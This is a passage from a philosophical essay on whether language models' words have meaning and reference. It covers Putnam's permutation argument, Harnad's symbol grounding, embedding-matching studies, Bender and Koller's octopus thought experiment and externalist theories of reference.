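The mathematician Max Newman made an argument against this hope in 1928, in reply to Bertrand Russell. Russell had proposed a year earlier that science tells us only about the structure of the physical world, meaning how its parts are related, and not what the parts are like in themselves. Newman objected that we would then learn only how many things the world contains. Any list of pairs of objects counts as a relation, so if there are enough objects, some relation among them will always have the required structure.

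Hilary Putnam raised a similar problem about language in *Models and Reality* (1980), using a theorem of mathematical logic. In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), he gave a simpler version, called the permutation argument because it works by swapping things around.

Suppose a tiny language has three true sentences: "Oslo is north of Rome", "Rome is north of Cairo" and "Oslo is north of Cairo". They all stay true if "Oslo" refers to Rome, "Rome" to Cairo and "Cairo" to Oslo, and "is north of" stands for a made-up relation that holds from Rome to Cairo, from Cairo to Oslo and from Rome to Oslo. We can assign the three names to the three cities in six ways, and all six keep the sentences true if we choose the relation to suit. Adding more sentences doesn't settle what the names refer to, because we can reinterpret the new words as well.

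The trick works only if we are free to reinterpret "is north of". If the phrase has to stand for the real relation, five of the six assignments fail. Putnam expected this reply and said that any explanation of what ties the phrase to the real relation is just more theory, whose words we can also reinterpret. David Lewis and others answered that a fact about the world ties the phrase to the relation, whether or not we can describe that fact in words that resist reinterpretation. Lewis added that some relations are better candidates for what a phrase means than an arbitrary list of pairs is.

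Lewis's answer seems right, and we need some answer of this kind because Putnam was writing about human language. If the permutation argument shows that a machine's words have no definite reference, it shows the same about ours, unless something besides the sentences we accept ties our words to things. A critic of machines therefore has to say what that something is and show that machines lack it. Harnad can do this. A person who says "horse" when horses walk past is not using the word for trees, even if the swap would work on paper.

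It also helps to have a second structure to compare with the first. Suppose you know the distances between three cities with the code names X, Y and Z. X to Y is 200 km, Y to Z is 300 km and X to Z is 400 km. You also have a map showing three cities at these distances. Only one of the six ways to match the code names to the cities on the map fits. If two of the distances were equal, two would fit, and if all three were equal, all six would. So an asymmetric structure can settle which name goes with which city, but only if both structures record the same relation and you already know what the points on the map are.

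### Matching without a key

Researchers can try this kind of matching on a large scale by using the distances between a language model's vectors. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) wanted to translate vectors between embedding models, which turn a passage of text into a single vector. Two such models usually give the same passage entirely different coordinates, and the researchers wanted to translate between them without any examples of a passage encoded by both.

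They trained a translator on a million passages for one model and a million different passages for the other. The translator had to produce vectors that a separate network could not easily distinguish from genuine ones. A vector translated into the other space and back had to return to where it started, and passages that were similar before translation had to remain similar afterwards. When the researchers removed either of the last two requirements, the translator they tested failed completely.

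With all of them in place, the translated vector's closest match among 8,192 candidates was the right one between 82% and 100% of the time, depending on the pair of models. Without translation, models from different families scored zero. On medical records, which are unlike the training text, scores ranged from 1% to 100%. With CLIP, a model trained partly on images, the best score was 72% and several were close to zero.

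In Harnad's terms, Jha and colleagues learned to translate between two Chinese-Chinese dictionaries. Their result is good evidence that text models share a great deal of structure, but not that the structure is connected to anything outside text.

Matching words with pictures is closer to what a defender needs. Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match!*, took ten categories, such as cats, dogs and aeroplanes. They computed an average vector for each category from a vision model and another from a language model. They then discarded the labels and kept only the distances between the vectors from each model. A program looked for the pairing of pictures and words, out of 3,628,800 possible, in which the two sets of distances agreed best. Guessing would get 10% of the pairs right. With a vision model called DINOv2, which learns from pictures without captions, the best results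 were 80% on one set of images and 100% on another.

So the place of "cat" among other words carries information about which pictures show cats. But the researchers needed pictures that had already been sorted to compute the average picture of a cat. When they let a program group the pictures by itself, the best accuracy was 51%. For larger problems, they chose categories for which the distances between words were known to agree well with the distances between pictures, which requires knowing the right answers beforehand. Accuracy still fell as the number of categories grew. Three other search methods found pairings that fitted somewhat less well than the best one, but on average these got only 19% to 38% of the pairs right.

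Schnaus and colleagues mention two further limits. Some structures are so symmetrical that several matches are equally good, as with the equal distances on the map. And some concepts, such as freedom of speech, have no picture to match.

### Do words and pictures converge?

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, that neural networks trained on different kinds of data converge on a shared model of reality as they become more capable. If so, such matches should improve. Their main evidence came from 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each picture, they used a vision model to find the ten most similar pictures and a language model to find the ten captions most similar to its own, then measured how much the two lists overlapped. The overlap was larger for better language models.

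Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated the test with far more pictures. The average overlap fell from 13.5% with 1,024 pairs to 0.8% with 15 million. They think the differences didn't show in the small collection because it contained few close neighbours. In a large one, the nearest picture to a photo of a car may show another car in the same pose, while the nearest caption may describe the same make of car from another angle. On this view, the arrangements of words and pictures match in broad categories but differ in the details. They also found that recent language models no longer follow the upward trend on tests of knowledge and reasoning.

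Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) raise another objection, about the measurements themselves. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, they showed that larger networks can look more alike by chance, because they have more dimensions and more layers to compare. They estimated this effect by shuffling the captions, then corrected for it. After the correction, the correlation between one measure of overall layout and language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. Agreement about which items are neighbours hardly changed, at about 0.85. They conclude that networks converge on which items are near each other, but not on a common overall layout.

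Neither objection is decisive. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) points out that these studies apply tests of different strength, so the same two models can pass one and fail another. It shows that the correction for chance can itself remove a trend, and it treats convergence of the overall layout as an open question. It also argues that overlap drops at least partly because a larger collection means measuring shorter distances. This can't be the whole explanation, because Koepke and colleagues found that pairs of vision models and pairs of language models kept overlaps of 35% to 62% in the same large collections.

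The trend also depends on the captions. In November 2026, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues found in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* that the upward trend does continue for newer language models when people write careful, detailed captions. With those captions, the correlation with scores on a general knowledge test was 0.66, compared with 0.46 for the Wikipedia captions. Overlap between words and pictures reached about 30%, well below the roughly 50% they found for two models of the same kind.

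Some of the similarity may have nothing to do with the world. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compares language models with one another and reports that untrained networks, with random weights, were more alike than trained ones. Networks with the same design process their inputs in similar ways before they have learned anything. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that even real convergence would not show what the shared states represent. If two frogs both responded to flies and to the occasional bee, their responses would match perfectly, but we would still need some other reason to say that they represent flies.

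Language and vision seem to share a coarse structure, which is enough to match some words with some pictures. This matters for the version of the dictionary task that Harnad considers impossible. A child with no language but normal eyesight already has a second structure, made up of the things she has seen. In principle, she could match the dictionary's pattern to that structure and work out which characters go with which things, so the task may be very hard for her rather than impossible. It looks impossible only for a learner who has experienced nothing but the dictionary.

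A model trained only on text is in that learner's position. In the experiments, researchers supplied the pictures and did the matching, and the pictures were of cats because someone had photographed a cat. The structure of the text narrows down what the words could refer to once it can be compared with another structure, which must already be connected to things.

### Circumventing the problem, or cheating?

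Language models do remarkably well for systems in this position. Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, conclude that the models have not solved the symbol grounding problem and have found a way around it, by using text whose words people have already grounded. They set out the idea in category theory, a branch of mathematics that describes things by the arrows between them. One route leads from a person with a question, through reading and interpreting texts, to a set of claims about the world. Another leads from the same person through a prompt, a model and the person's interpretation of its output. If h is the person's situation, the model's answer is sound when

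P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h),

meaning that every claim in it is one that a well-informed reader could have drawn from reliable texts. Any other claim counts as a hallucination. If good baking books support two explanations for a dense loaf and the chatbot offers one of them, its answer is sound. If it blames the full moon, it is hallucinating.

This standard measures agreement with human sources, so a sound answer can be false if all the books are wrong. A correct discovery that no reader could have drawn from existing texts would count as a hallucination, and Floridi and colleagues accept that hallucinations can be true.

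Their diagram also has an arrow for experience that runs directly from people to the world, but no such arrow from the model. The diagram shows their view clearly but can't prove it alone, since someone who thinks models connect to the world through text or feedback would draw the arrows differently.

In *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding*, a reply from December 2025, Harnad agrees that the models are ungrounded but rejects the word "circumvent" and says they are cheating. Turing's test was meant to find a system that can do what people do with words, and a language model passes by drawing on nearly everything that grounded people have written, which he compares to a "superhuman database of crib notes". He also thinks the experience arrow is too weak, because grounding takes more than receiving input from things and naming them. A system must also be able to act on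 them, and to learn from mistakes which kinds of thing to eat, avoid or pick up. By this standard, adding pictures to a model's training doesn't solve the problem either.

People also get much of their vocabulary from what others have said and written, so one could reply that they are no different from language models. Harnad answers that people can use definitions because they build on categories they have learned directly. A language model has no such base, and in his view it can't learn from definitions even indirectly. It can still teach us new words, as a dictionary can, because only the learner needs to be grounded. This difference is a reason to treat people and machines differently, but it depends on his claim that the base has to come from sensing and acting, which the dictionary graphs don't establish.

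He is less clear about how much grounding is required. In one place he says that a system must have learned enough categories directly to make up a smallest grounding set, and that about 1,000 words might be enough. But he also says that grounding requires a robot whose abilities, in action as well as in words, are indistinguishable from a normal person's. A language model installed in a robot that had learned to recognise and handle 1,000 kinds of thing would meet the first requirement but fall far short of the second. If the first is what matters, engineers could close the gap between such machines and us without building anything much like a person.

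## The octopus on the telegraph cable: learning from words alone

Searle's room gives perfect answers by design, so no test could expose it. The computational linguists Bender and Koller make a claim that a test could prove wrong. In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), they argue that a system trained only on text cannot learn what the text means, and will therefore fail a sensitive enough test of natural language understanding (NLU).

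### Expressions and intents

Suppose a guest says "It's cold in here" because she wants you to shut the window. The sentence is an expression, e, and what she wants to get across is her communicative intent, i. Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between the two,

M ⊆ E × I,

where E is the set of expressions and I the set of intents. M contains every pair (e, i) in which a speaker can use e to convey i. To understand an expression is to recover i from e.

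Knowing English gives you only the sentence's conventional meaning, which is the same on every occasion, here that the temperature is low. To connect the sentence to the window and work out what the guest wants, you also use the situation and your guesses about her state of mind. Intents are usually about something outside language, such as a window, a bank account or an imaginary world. Conventional meanings also connect to something outside language, because we can check them against some model of the world.

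Bender and Koller use "language model" to mean any system trained only to predict strings of text. Its training data contain many expressions but no intents or conventional meanings. They conclude that the data provide too little signal to learn how expressions relate to either.

### A catapult and a bear

In the thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate desert islands. They find telegraphs that earlier visitors left behind and start sending each other messages through an underwater cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns. In time it can predict B's replies very accurately. Then it gets lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

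The octopus handles small talk well, since small talk mostly keeps people company and the replies only have to be coherent. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends B instructions for building one and asks for suggestions. The octopus doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, but B often replied "Cool idea, great job!" to similar messages, so the octopus sends that. A may well be satisfied, but only because she assumes a person wrote the reply and works out what that person must have meant.

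Finally, an angry bear chases A. She grabs a couple of sticks and asks how to make a weapon from them. The octopus can't give a useful answer, and A would discover the deception if she survived.

Bender and Koller gave A's plea to GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. The output was "You're not going to get away with this!" They then tried a longer prompt in which a survivalist is about to give advice. In one continuation, the advice was to punch the bear with a stick and run to the store. In another, it was to place the sticks over one's head. None of GPT-2's five completions of "Three plus five equals" was correct. Bender and Koller argued that no pure language model could do this sum.

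### The claim in principle and the prediction

Even if text alone can't in principle teach a system what words mean, it doesn't follow that such a system will eventually say something that reveals that it doesn't understand. That prediction also assumes that some good replies are impossible without meaning. Bender and Koller argue that people constantly have new things to say, so an octopus that hadn't learned meaning would need to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. This is a weak argument, because there are infinitely many sums too, and anyone who has learned a method for adding can do new ones without memorising the answers.

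Part of the prediction failed within months. GPT-3, released in 2020, was larger than GPT-2 and trained on more text, but its developers had still trained it only to predict text. *To Dissect an Octopus* (Julian Michael, 2020) reports that the blogger Gwern Branwen gave GPT-3 some of Bender and Koller's prompts. GPT-3 got the arithmetic right and, after some work on the prompt's wording, produced reasonable advice about the bear. The arithmetic is the clearer result because Bender and Koller had said that no pure language model could do it.

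The chatbots of 2026 handle the bear and the sum without special wording and can also discuss the catapult. They are worse evidence about what text alone can teach, because their developers also train them on pictures, human ratings and tasks with checkable results. Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, think this move beyond text alone makes Bender and Koller's scepticism look prescient in some respects. That seems generous, since GPT-3, trained on text alone, had already passed tests that GPT-2 failed.

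Still, passing tests would not refute the claim in principle. If meaning is a relation between words and something else, then correct text doesn't prove that a system has it, as Searle argued. In the online discussion of the paper, Bender wrote that the point was really what the octopus's input lacked, not whether the octopus could fool A. In *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'* (2026), she and Nanna Inie say that even flawless performance of a task associated with intelligence doesn't make a system intelligent. Koller put more weight on the prediction, and said that unrestricted conversation would eventually expose a system that had learned only form.

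The prediction that there is some test the system would fail is hard to refute, because however many tests it passes, a critic can say that none was sensitive enough. Julian Michael recalls a 2015 panel on the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of common sense. Someone asked Leora Morgenstern, one of its proposers, what it would mean if a statistical system passed. She said it would mean that the challenge was "not the test we thought it was". She was right, as researchers later found flaws that made it easier than intended, but a critic who gives this answer every time is no longer responding to evidence.

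The octopus story persuades because we expect the octopus to fail. If the octopus's performance is irrelevant to the claim in principle, the story can't support that claim either. The claim then depends on the definition of meaning and on the argument that text carries too little signal.

We can check the second of these using another of Bender and Koller's thought experiments. They imagine a model trained on English text and given a large collection of unlabelled photographs, with nothing connecting the two. They hold that the text contains no information about which things in the world a speaker might be referring to. The matching experiments by Schnaus and colleagues came close to this set-up. They worked well only with pictures that people had already sorted, but they showed that words carry some information about which pictures they go with, so "no information" is too strong.

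### Most people could not help with the bear either

Most people who understand English don't know how to fight off a bear with sticks, so giving useful advice about bears can't be a condition of understanding. Gubelmann (2024), in *Pragmatic Norms Are All You Need*, credits this reply to Sahlgren and Carlsson's *The Singleton Fallacy* (2021). It is a symmetry reply that questions the critic's standard by applying it to people.

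It doesn't show that the octopus is in the same position as an ordinary person. Someone who knows nothing about bears still knows what A is asking for. He could pick up a stick and see whether it bends, or tell her honestly that he has no idea. Bender and Koller wanted to point out that B draws on more than a record of earlier messages when he answers.

Sahlgren and Carlsson also ask what would happen if the octopus had tapped the transatlantic internet cable and read twenty years of web traffic. They think it might say something reasonably creative about sticks and bears. Gubelmann adds two more islanders, C and D, who have become world-class bear fighters and talk about nothing else. An octopus that listened to them for long enough could advise A well, although it would never have connected the word "stick" with a stick.

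So the octopus could overcome its failure with more text of the same kind. Bender and Koller had said that the amount of text was irrelevant to their argument. It may be irrelevant to their claim in principle, but it matters in the bear example. The catapult is a harder case because A has only just invented it, so the octopus would have to combine what people say about ropes, levers and coconuts into advice that nobody has given before.

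Sahlgren and Carlsson mainly object that Bender and Koller treat understanding as a single thing. Understanding the instruction "perform a backflip and land in a split" could mean being able to write sensibly about it, recognise an acrobat doing it or do it yourself. Most people who can do the first two can't do the third. A model trained on text has at most the first kind of understanding. Sahlgren and Carlsson see no reason in theory why this shouldn't count as real understanding, though they agree that such a model could not recognise a bear.

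They also argue that Bender and Koller's definition has the odd consequence that a simple scripted program for booking restaurant tables understands language more fully than a model that does nearly as well as people on reading tests. This is because the program can sort a caller's replies into a few intents. Bender and Koller could accept that the program recovers a few intents and the model recovers none, but they would then be using "understand" in a way that few people do.

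### Does meaning need a link from words to things?

Gubelmann thinks the grounding problem comes from a mistaken theory of meaning. According to what he calls correspondence theories, a word has meaning because it maps onto something in the world. If that is right, a system without that mapping produces words with no meaning, and grounding is a serious problem.

Gubelmann prefers a pragmatic theory, based on the work of the philosopher Robert Brandom, on which meaning comes from a community's norms for using sentences. "This is a dog" means something because English speakers treat some uses of it as correct and others as incorrect. "Tkr br drkg" means nothing because there are no norms for using it. People who follow norms leave patterns in what they write, and a language model could infer the norms from those patterns. He says this theory predicts no limit in principle to what models can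 do with words, while the correspondence theory predicts that there is one. He thinks the success of recent models favours the pragmatic theory.

Their success does count against Bender and Koller's prediction. But it can't settle which theory of meaning is right, because a follower of Searle expects that a machine could perform perfectly without meaning anything. The pragmatic theory also still ties meaning to the world. Gubelmann's example of a norm is that you can use "This is a dog" to claim that the thing you are pointing at is a dog. The octopus can learn which remarks about dogs people accept, but that norm also covers what to say when a dog walks into the room. A further question, for people as well as machines, is whether reproducing the patterns amounts to following the norms.

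In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) argue that a word's meaning consists largely in its conceptual role. They point out that "perpetual motion machine" is meaningful although no such machine could exist, and that a treaty is still valid if someone destroys the paper it is written on.

Their best example is the postage stamp. We can all picture one, but a country could make its stamps from clear glass, or make them larger than a house for very large packages. You know what "postage stamp" means without having considered such cases, so your knowledge can't be a list of the things the word refers to. Roughly, you know that people pay for a stamp and attach it to a letter so that someone will deliver it. The idea of a stamp changes with the idea of payment, so when credit cards appeared, people knew at once that they could buy stamps with them.

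Scientific terms work in a similar way. The equation f = ma relates force, mass and acceleration. Most of us can say very little about what force and mass ultimately are, but we don't find the equation meaningless.

On this view, a model that finds it probable that people attach stamps to letters has already learned part of what "stamp" means. Piantadosi and Hill compare this to working out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements, which is possible because gravity produced those movements, just as human concepts produced the text. They also conclude that we can tell whether a system has meanings only by examining how its internal states relate to one another, not from its training data or training task. If they are right, Bender and Koller can't rule out that a model has meanings just by pointing out that its training data are only text.

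Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as one optional part of a word's role, which matters for some words and not others. The octopus lacks some parts of the concept of a coconut, such as what one looks like. They compare the octopus with people who don't know that water is H₂O and so couldn't identify water by its chemical composition.

The comparison is uneven because people who have never heard of H₂O have drunk water and can point to it, whereas the octopus has had no such contact with anything its words refer to. Some words have meaning without referring to anything, but that doesn't show that a whole language could. "Stamp" depends on "letter" and "pay", and Harnad would say that this chain of dependence has to stop somewhere. The examples do show that meaning has parts, some of which are relations among concepts. It is therefore too simple to say that the octopus learned no meaning,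 and it is more useful to ask which parts it learned. It might even have acquired some reference from A and B, if people can pass on what their words refer to.

### What assertions can and cannot reveal

Writers often state outright that two things are the same. A programmer may assert in code that x equals 3, and a novelist may write that the stranger was the captain's brother. Since writers mostly try to say true things, a learner might use such statements as clues to meaning. Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, worked out how much a learner could infer from these clues.

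Their learner can ask whether any two expressions have the same value in a given context, and it always gets a true answer. It has to give each expression a code, so that comparing two codes shows whether the expressions have the same value in whatever context they appear.

This is possible if every expression has the same value wherever it occurs. Take a language of sums such as "2+6" and "5+3". To find the code for "2+6", the learner goes through all possible strings, shortest first, and asks whether each one equals "2+6". The first yes comes at "8", so the code is the position of "8" in the list. "5+3" gets the same code, so the learner can tell that the two sums are equal. It can compare any other pair the same way. But it has learned nothing about what eight is or about people using numbers to count things.

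The method can fail when an expression's value depends on its context. Suppose there is a secret number M, which may be infinite, and the learner wants to know when "n is less than M" has the same value as "true". It asks about n = 5, n = 80 and n = 1,000, and each time the answer is yes. These answers fit both an infinite M, for which the two expressions are always equal, and M = 1,001, for which they stop being equal at n = 1,001. The learner therefore produces the same codes in both cases, and the codes must be wrong in one of them. More questions don't help, because M could always be one more than the largest number the learner asks about.

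Merrill and colleagues compare M to a cryptographic key. Anyone who knows it can work out every expression in the language, but no finite number of assertions is guaranteed to reveal it. They take this as support for Bender and Koller and think a similar result probably holds for natural languages, though they say they haven't proved anything about them.

The result is limited because it requires the learner to be right about every number, however large. If n can't be more than a million, about 20 well-chosen questions are enough to find M, because each one can halve the remaining range. A person with only the assertions could do no better than the machine. People do better in practice because they can sometimes find out M another way, such as by asking whoever chose it.

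Cheng and Cotterell prove a different limit, which concerns what a speaker intends. In Mandarin, you can ask "Do you have chewing gum?" without saying "you". Suppose that, from the words alone, "you" and "she" are equally likely. The listener then lacks one bit of information and will guess right half the time. If the two of you have just had dinner together, the situation makes it obvious who you mean. In general,

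H(intent | words) = H(intent | words, context) + I(intent; context | words).

H measures the uncertainty that remains, and I measures how much the context removes. In the chewing gum example, the first term on the right is zero and the second is one bit. Cheng and Cotterell show that the uncertainty on the left limits how often any system can recover the intent from the words, however much text it has read.

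They tested this on about 900,000 lines of Chinese television subtitles, a fifth of which leave out the pronoun. They calculated that no system could identify the right pronoun more than about 93% of the time. A simple rule, which copies the pronoun if there is one and otherwise guesses "I", scored 85%. Predictions based on the internal states of six models, three of them trained on pictures as well as text, were not much better.

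But the limit applies to any listener, including a person reading the same lines one at a time. It also concerns an utterance without its context, which Cheng and Cotterell define to include the earlier conversation. The octopus hears all of that conversation, and a chatbot usually has it too. The limit matters for the octopus only when the surrounding messages don't settle what A means, as when she says "this one" and holds up a stick.

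### Are people parrots too?

The doubters' best-known phrase, "stochastic parrots", comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by Bender, Gebru and two colleagues. "Stochastic" means involving chance. The paper was mainly about the costs of ever larger models and the quality of their data, but it also described a language model as a system that stitches together pieces of language according to how likely they are to combine, "without any reference to meaning".

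Soon after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, answered the charge that language models are stochastic parrots: "i am a stochastic parrot, and so r u". Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, argues more seriously that a system can't predict the next word of a good answer unless it has understood the question, and that models understand in much the same way as we do. *Language Models Model Language* (2025) follows the Polish linguist Witold Mańczak in holding that a language is the totality of its texts, so language models show what language has always been. But it adds that models are imperfect because they model only language, and Bender and Koller could agree with that.

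People predict words. Piantadosi and Hill call prediction a central part of how people process language, and cite a 1999 experiment by Gerry Altmann and Yuki Kamide in which listeners looked at a picture of a boy, a cake and some toys. When they heard "The boy will eat the cake", their eyes moved to the cake before they heard the word "cake". When the verb was "move", they waited for the noun. Piantadosi and Hill also report that, of the models of language that researchers have compared with brain recordings, those trained on the most text best account for the brain's activity.

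This supports the modest claim that predicting words doesn't rule out understanding them. It doesn't show that people are parrots in Bender's sense, because such a parrot predicts words without regard to their meaning. The listeners looked at the cake because they knew it was the only thing in the picture that anyone could eat, and they were partly predicting an object rather than a word.

People and models also learn very differently. By common estimates, a child hears around 100 million words before the teenage years, while a large model trains on trillions, so the model probably depends more than the child does on patterns in the text.

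Bender and Koller argue that children need interaction with other people, as well as words, to learn a language. They cite research showing that infants learning English can pick up Mandarin sound distinctions from a few sessions with a live speaker, but not from television or radio. Toddlers learn a new word from someone who is paying attention to the same object as they are, but not from someone speaking behind a screen. Dutch children who choose to watch German television don't learn German from it.

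These findings show that children need shared attention, but they are weaker evidence that text can't teach meaning to a different kind of learner. Those children didn't learn German even though German television shows the things people are talking about. They had more than form to learn from, but no one to interact with.

People also speak for a purpose. You say "Door!" to get someone to open it. Sahlgren and Carlsson accept that a language model has no purposes of its own, and that the person who prompts it usually supplies them. Piantadosi and Hill thought models probably do some implicit planning. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced the internal activity of their model Claude 3.5 Haiku and found some evidence that it plans text before producing it, which a parrot doesn't do. But planning how a sentence will end is very different from wanting someone to open a door, so Altman's comparison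 still leaves out much of why people talk.

Bender has not changed her mind. In El Español's interview *Emily Bender, experta en IA* (7 November 2026), she says that we imagine a mind behind a chatbot's text because people use context and knowledge when they produce language, but in this case the mind doesn't exist. She blames the companies for encouraging the illusion, for example by having chatbots say "I" and show the moving dots that suggest someone is typing. She also thinks that treating machines as human leads us to dehumanise ourselves and other people. This is the closest she comes in the interview to answering Altman, but it is an objection to the effects of the comparison, which could be accurate even if it is harmful.

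She gives a better argument in El País' *Emily Bender y Alex Hanna* (2026). When we read, we automatically ask what the writer believed and was trying to convey, and we do the same with a chatbot's output. Our impression that the output means something would therefore be just as strong if it meant nothing. This is a good reason not to trust the impression, but it doesn't show the impression is wrong.

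In the same interview, Bender says that language models only manipulate form. The 2020 argument doesn't establish this for current chatbots. Bender and Koller said then that it didn't apply to systems trained on more than form, and that such a system could conceivably learn meaning to the extent that its data represent what people intend. Bender tells El Español that companies have hired people to write dialogues and possible replies. Their examples showed the model what users want and what counts as a helpful answer. To extend the argument to today's chatbots, she would have to show that this training, along with the pictures and the checkable tasks, gives a model no information about what people mean.

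## Peano and the elm: do borrowed words refer?

The octopus has never seen a coconut, but people also talk about things they have never seen and could not recognise. Hilary Putnam admitted that he could not tell an elm from a beech, and that his idea of an elm was exactly the same as his idea of a beech. Yet if he had pointed to an elm and said "That's a beech", he would have been wrong. His word "beech" must therefore have referred to beeches, even though nothing he knew about trees could have made it do so.

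*Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2024) describes a more extreme case. Luke, a logic student, has read exactly one sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano. It says he proved in 1931 that arithmetic is incomplete (roughly, that no usable list of axioms can settle every question about numbers). Kurt Gödel actually proved this, but Luke believes what he read and texts it to a friend. If "Peano" in his message just meant "the man who proved that arithmetic is incomplete", the word would refer to Gödel and the message would be true. The message is false, so the word refers to Peano, even though Luke's only substantial belief about him is wrong.

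### Chains, experts and Twin Earth

Putnam and Saul Kripke used cases like these in the 1970s to argue for externalism, the view that what a word refers to depends partly on history and surroundings. In Kripke's picture, someone first gives a thing a name, as at a baptism. Other people learn the name from those who were there and pass it on. Luke's "Peano" goes back through the article he read, and through the books and teachers behind it, to people who knew Peano. The picture is simplified, since most words did not begin with a baptism, but it shows how a word can refer to a thing the speaker knows nothing about.

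Putnam added what he called the division of linguistic labour. Some people can tell elms from beeches, and the rest of us rely on them, using "elm" for whatever they would count as an elm.

Putnam's best-known example is Twin Earth, a planet exactly like ours except that its rivers and seas contain a different compound, XYZ, which looks and tastes just like water. Suppose nobody on either planet knows chemistry yet. An Earthling and her double believe the same things about what they call "water", but her word refers to H₂O and her double's refers to XYZ. The difference comes from the liquid people on each planet were dealing with when they used the word.

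### Text with a history

Mandelkern and Linzen apply this to language models. If ants crawling in the sand happened to trace the words "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", the marks would look like Luke's message, but they wouldn't refer to Peano, because no history would connect them to him. A model trained on the article that Luke read might produce the same false sentence. Would its "Peano" be like the ants' or like Luke's?

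The doubter compares the model to the ants, because it receives only form, and form doesn't determine reference. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the model receives forms that people had already used to refer to things. The history of those uses connects "Peano" to Peano whether or not the model can discover that history. Luke can't discover it from his one sentence either, and he is mistaken about the person it leads back to.

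If externalists are right, a lack of experience or knowledge does not prevent a model's words from referring. But the model must still be connected to the history in the right way, and Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have settled whether it is. Their evidence is that chatbots take part in conversation in ordinary ways, so they look more like members of our speech community than ants do. This evidence is rather weak, because developers train models to produce text that resembles what members of the community write.

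They also imagine Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with the world is a screen that shows text and responds to his brainwaves. Over time he learns to write messages such as "Get me out of here!" and, eventually, Luke's sentence about Peano. Most of us would say that Izzy had referred to Peano. If so, reference doesn't require perceiving anything but words. But Izzy is a human who wants to get out, and we assume that he means something by what he writes. The case is less helpful for judging a system whose wants and intentions are in dispute.

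### Water and oxygen

Ostertag, in *Language Models and Externalism* (2025), objects that a word's history can't in general explain what it refers to. He relies on a theory of explanation on which "Why this?" always means "Why this rather than that?" For example, only people with untreated syphilis develop paresis, and most of them don't. If John has paresis and José doesn't, John's untreated syphilis explains the difference, provided that José never had syphilis. If José had it too, something else must explain the difference.

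History explains why "water" refers to H₂O rather than XYZ, since there was never any XYZ on Earth, but it doesn't explain why the word refers to H₂O rather than oxygen, because people who dealt with water were always dealing with oxygen too. Perhaps we defer to chemists, who use "water" only for pure samples of H₂O. Ostertag answers that chemists also ask for glasses of water and fill warm water baths, and that even in scientific work, the purity required depends on the experiment. To defer to the right uses, ordinary speakers would need some way of picking them out, which brings back the beliefs and abilities that the simple appeal to history was meant to avoid.

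This is a real difficulty for anyone who wants to explain reference by causes alone, but it is less of a difficulty for borrowers. Earlier speakers already made "water" a word for the compound and not for one of its elements, however they did it, so a child who learns the word today doesn't have to. Ostertag's argument shows that the word's history has to include people who classified things and had purposes in doing so, and a model's training text comes from such people.

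Ostertag's better objection is that Kripke never thought a causal link was enough for reference. For Kripke, someone who picks up a name must also "intend when he learns it to use it with the same reference" as the person he heard it from. If you hear the name "Napoleon" and decide to give it to your pet aardvark, your use of the name has a causal link to the emperor but refers to the aardvark. Ostertag accepts that models' words could refer if models can have such intentions, or if reference turns out not to require them, but he doubts that either is true.

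Baggio and Murphy (2024) raise an internalist objection in *On the referential capacity of language models*. Internalists look for meaning mainly in the speaker's mind. Baggio and Murphy accept the argument for a narrow class of expressions but warn against generalising from it. The class might be narrow because many expressions don't have a fixed reference that one speaker can pass to another, as "Peano" and "elm" do. "This tree" refers to a different tree depending on where the speaker is looking, and "although" doesn't refer to anything. So even if the argument fully succeeded for names, it would leave most of language unexplained. Koch defends a Kripkean theory of reference for language models, but only for names and terms for kinds of thing.

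### Does a borrower have to intend anything?

Mandelkern and Linzen had themselves considered whether reference requires an intention. They reject a demanding version, on which a speaker must intend to refer to whatever fits her beliefs, because Luke's beliefs fit Gödel. On a more modest version, she must intend the word to refer to whatever it refers to in her community. Small children refer to things without thinking about words and communities, so this version requires at most an implicit sense of using words as others do. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a language model has anything like this, and warn against holding it to a higher standard than a child.

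Others think the answer is clearly no. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless*, argue that words have literal meaning only if they are produced with certain intentions, that language models can't plausibly have those intentions, and that deference to other speakers can't take their place. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* compares interpreting a chatbot's answers with looking for messages about the future in a sheep's liver, since in both cases we can read meaning into a pattern even though nobody is telling us anything.

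The liver is a poor comparison, because its pattern has nothing to do with the future, whereas a chatbot writes "Peano" because people wrote about Peano. In Kripke's aardvark case, the speaker's intention separates continuing an existing use of a name from starting a new one. Training gives a model a strong disposition to continue existing uses. If you tell it that "Napoleon" is now your aardvark, it can use the name that way for the rest of the conversation, but return to the emperor when you ask about Waterloo. Something in the model therefore does at least part of what Kripke wanted the intention to do.

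Intentions also sometimes seem necessary to determine which of two senses a word has. In "Kim won't eat the kiwi", "kiwi" might mean the fruit or the bird. Mandelkern and Linzen point out that a model's vectors for an ambiguous word fall into separate groups, one for each sense, so we can often tell which sense applies without assuming the model has intentions. Critics will say that a disposition and well-separated vectors are still not an intention. But they then need to explain why reference requires more than this, without also implying that toddlers can't refer.

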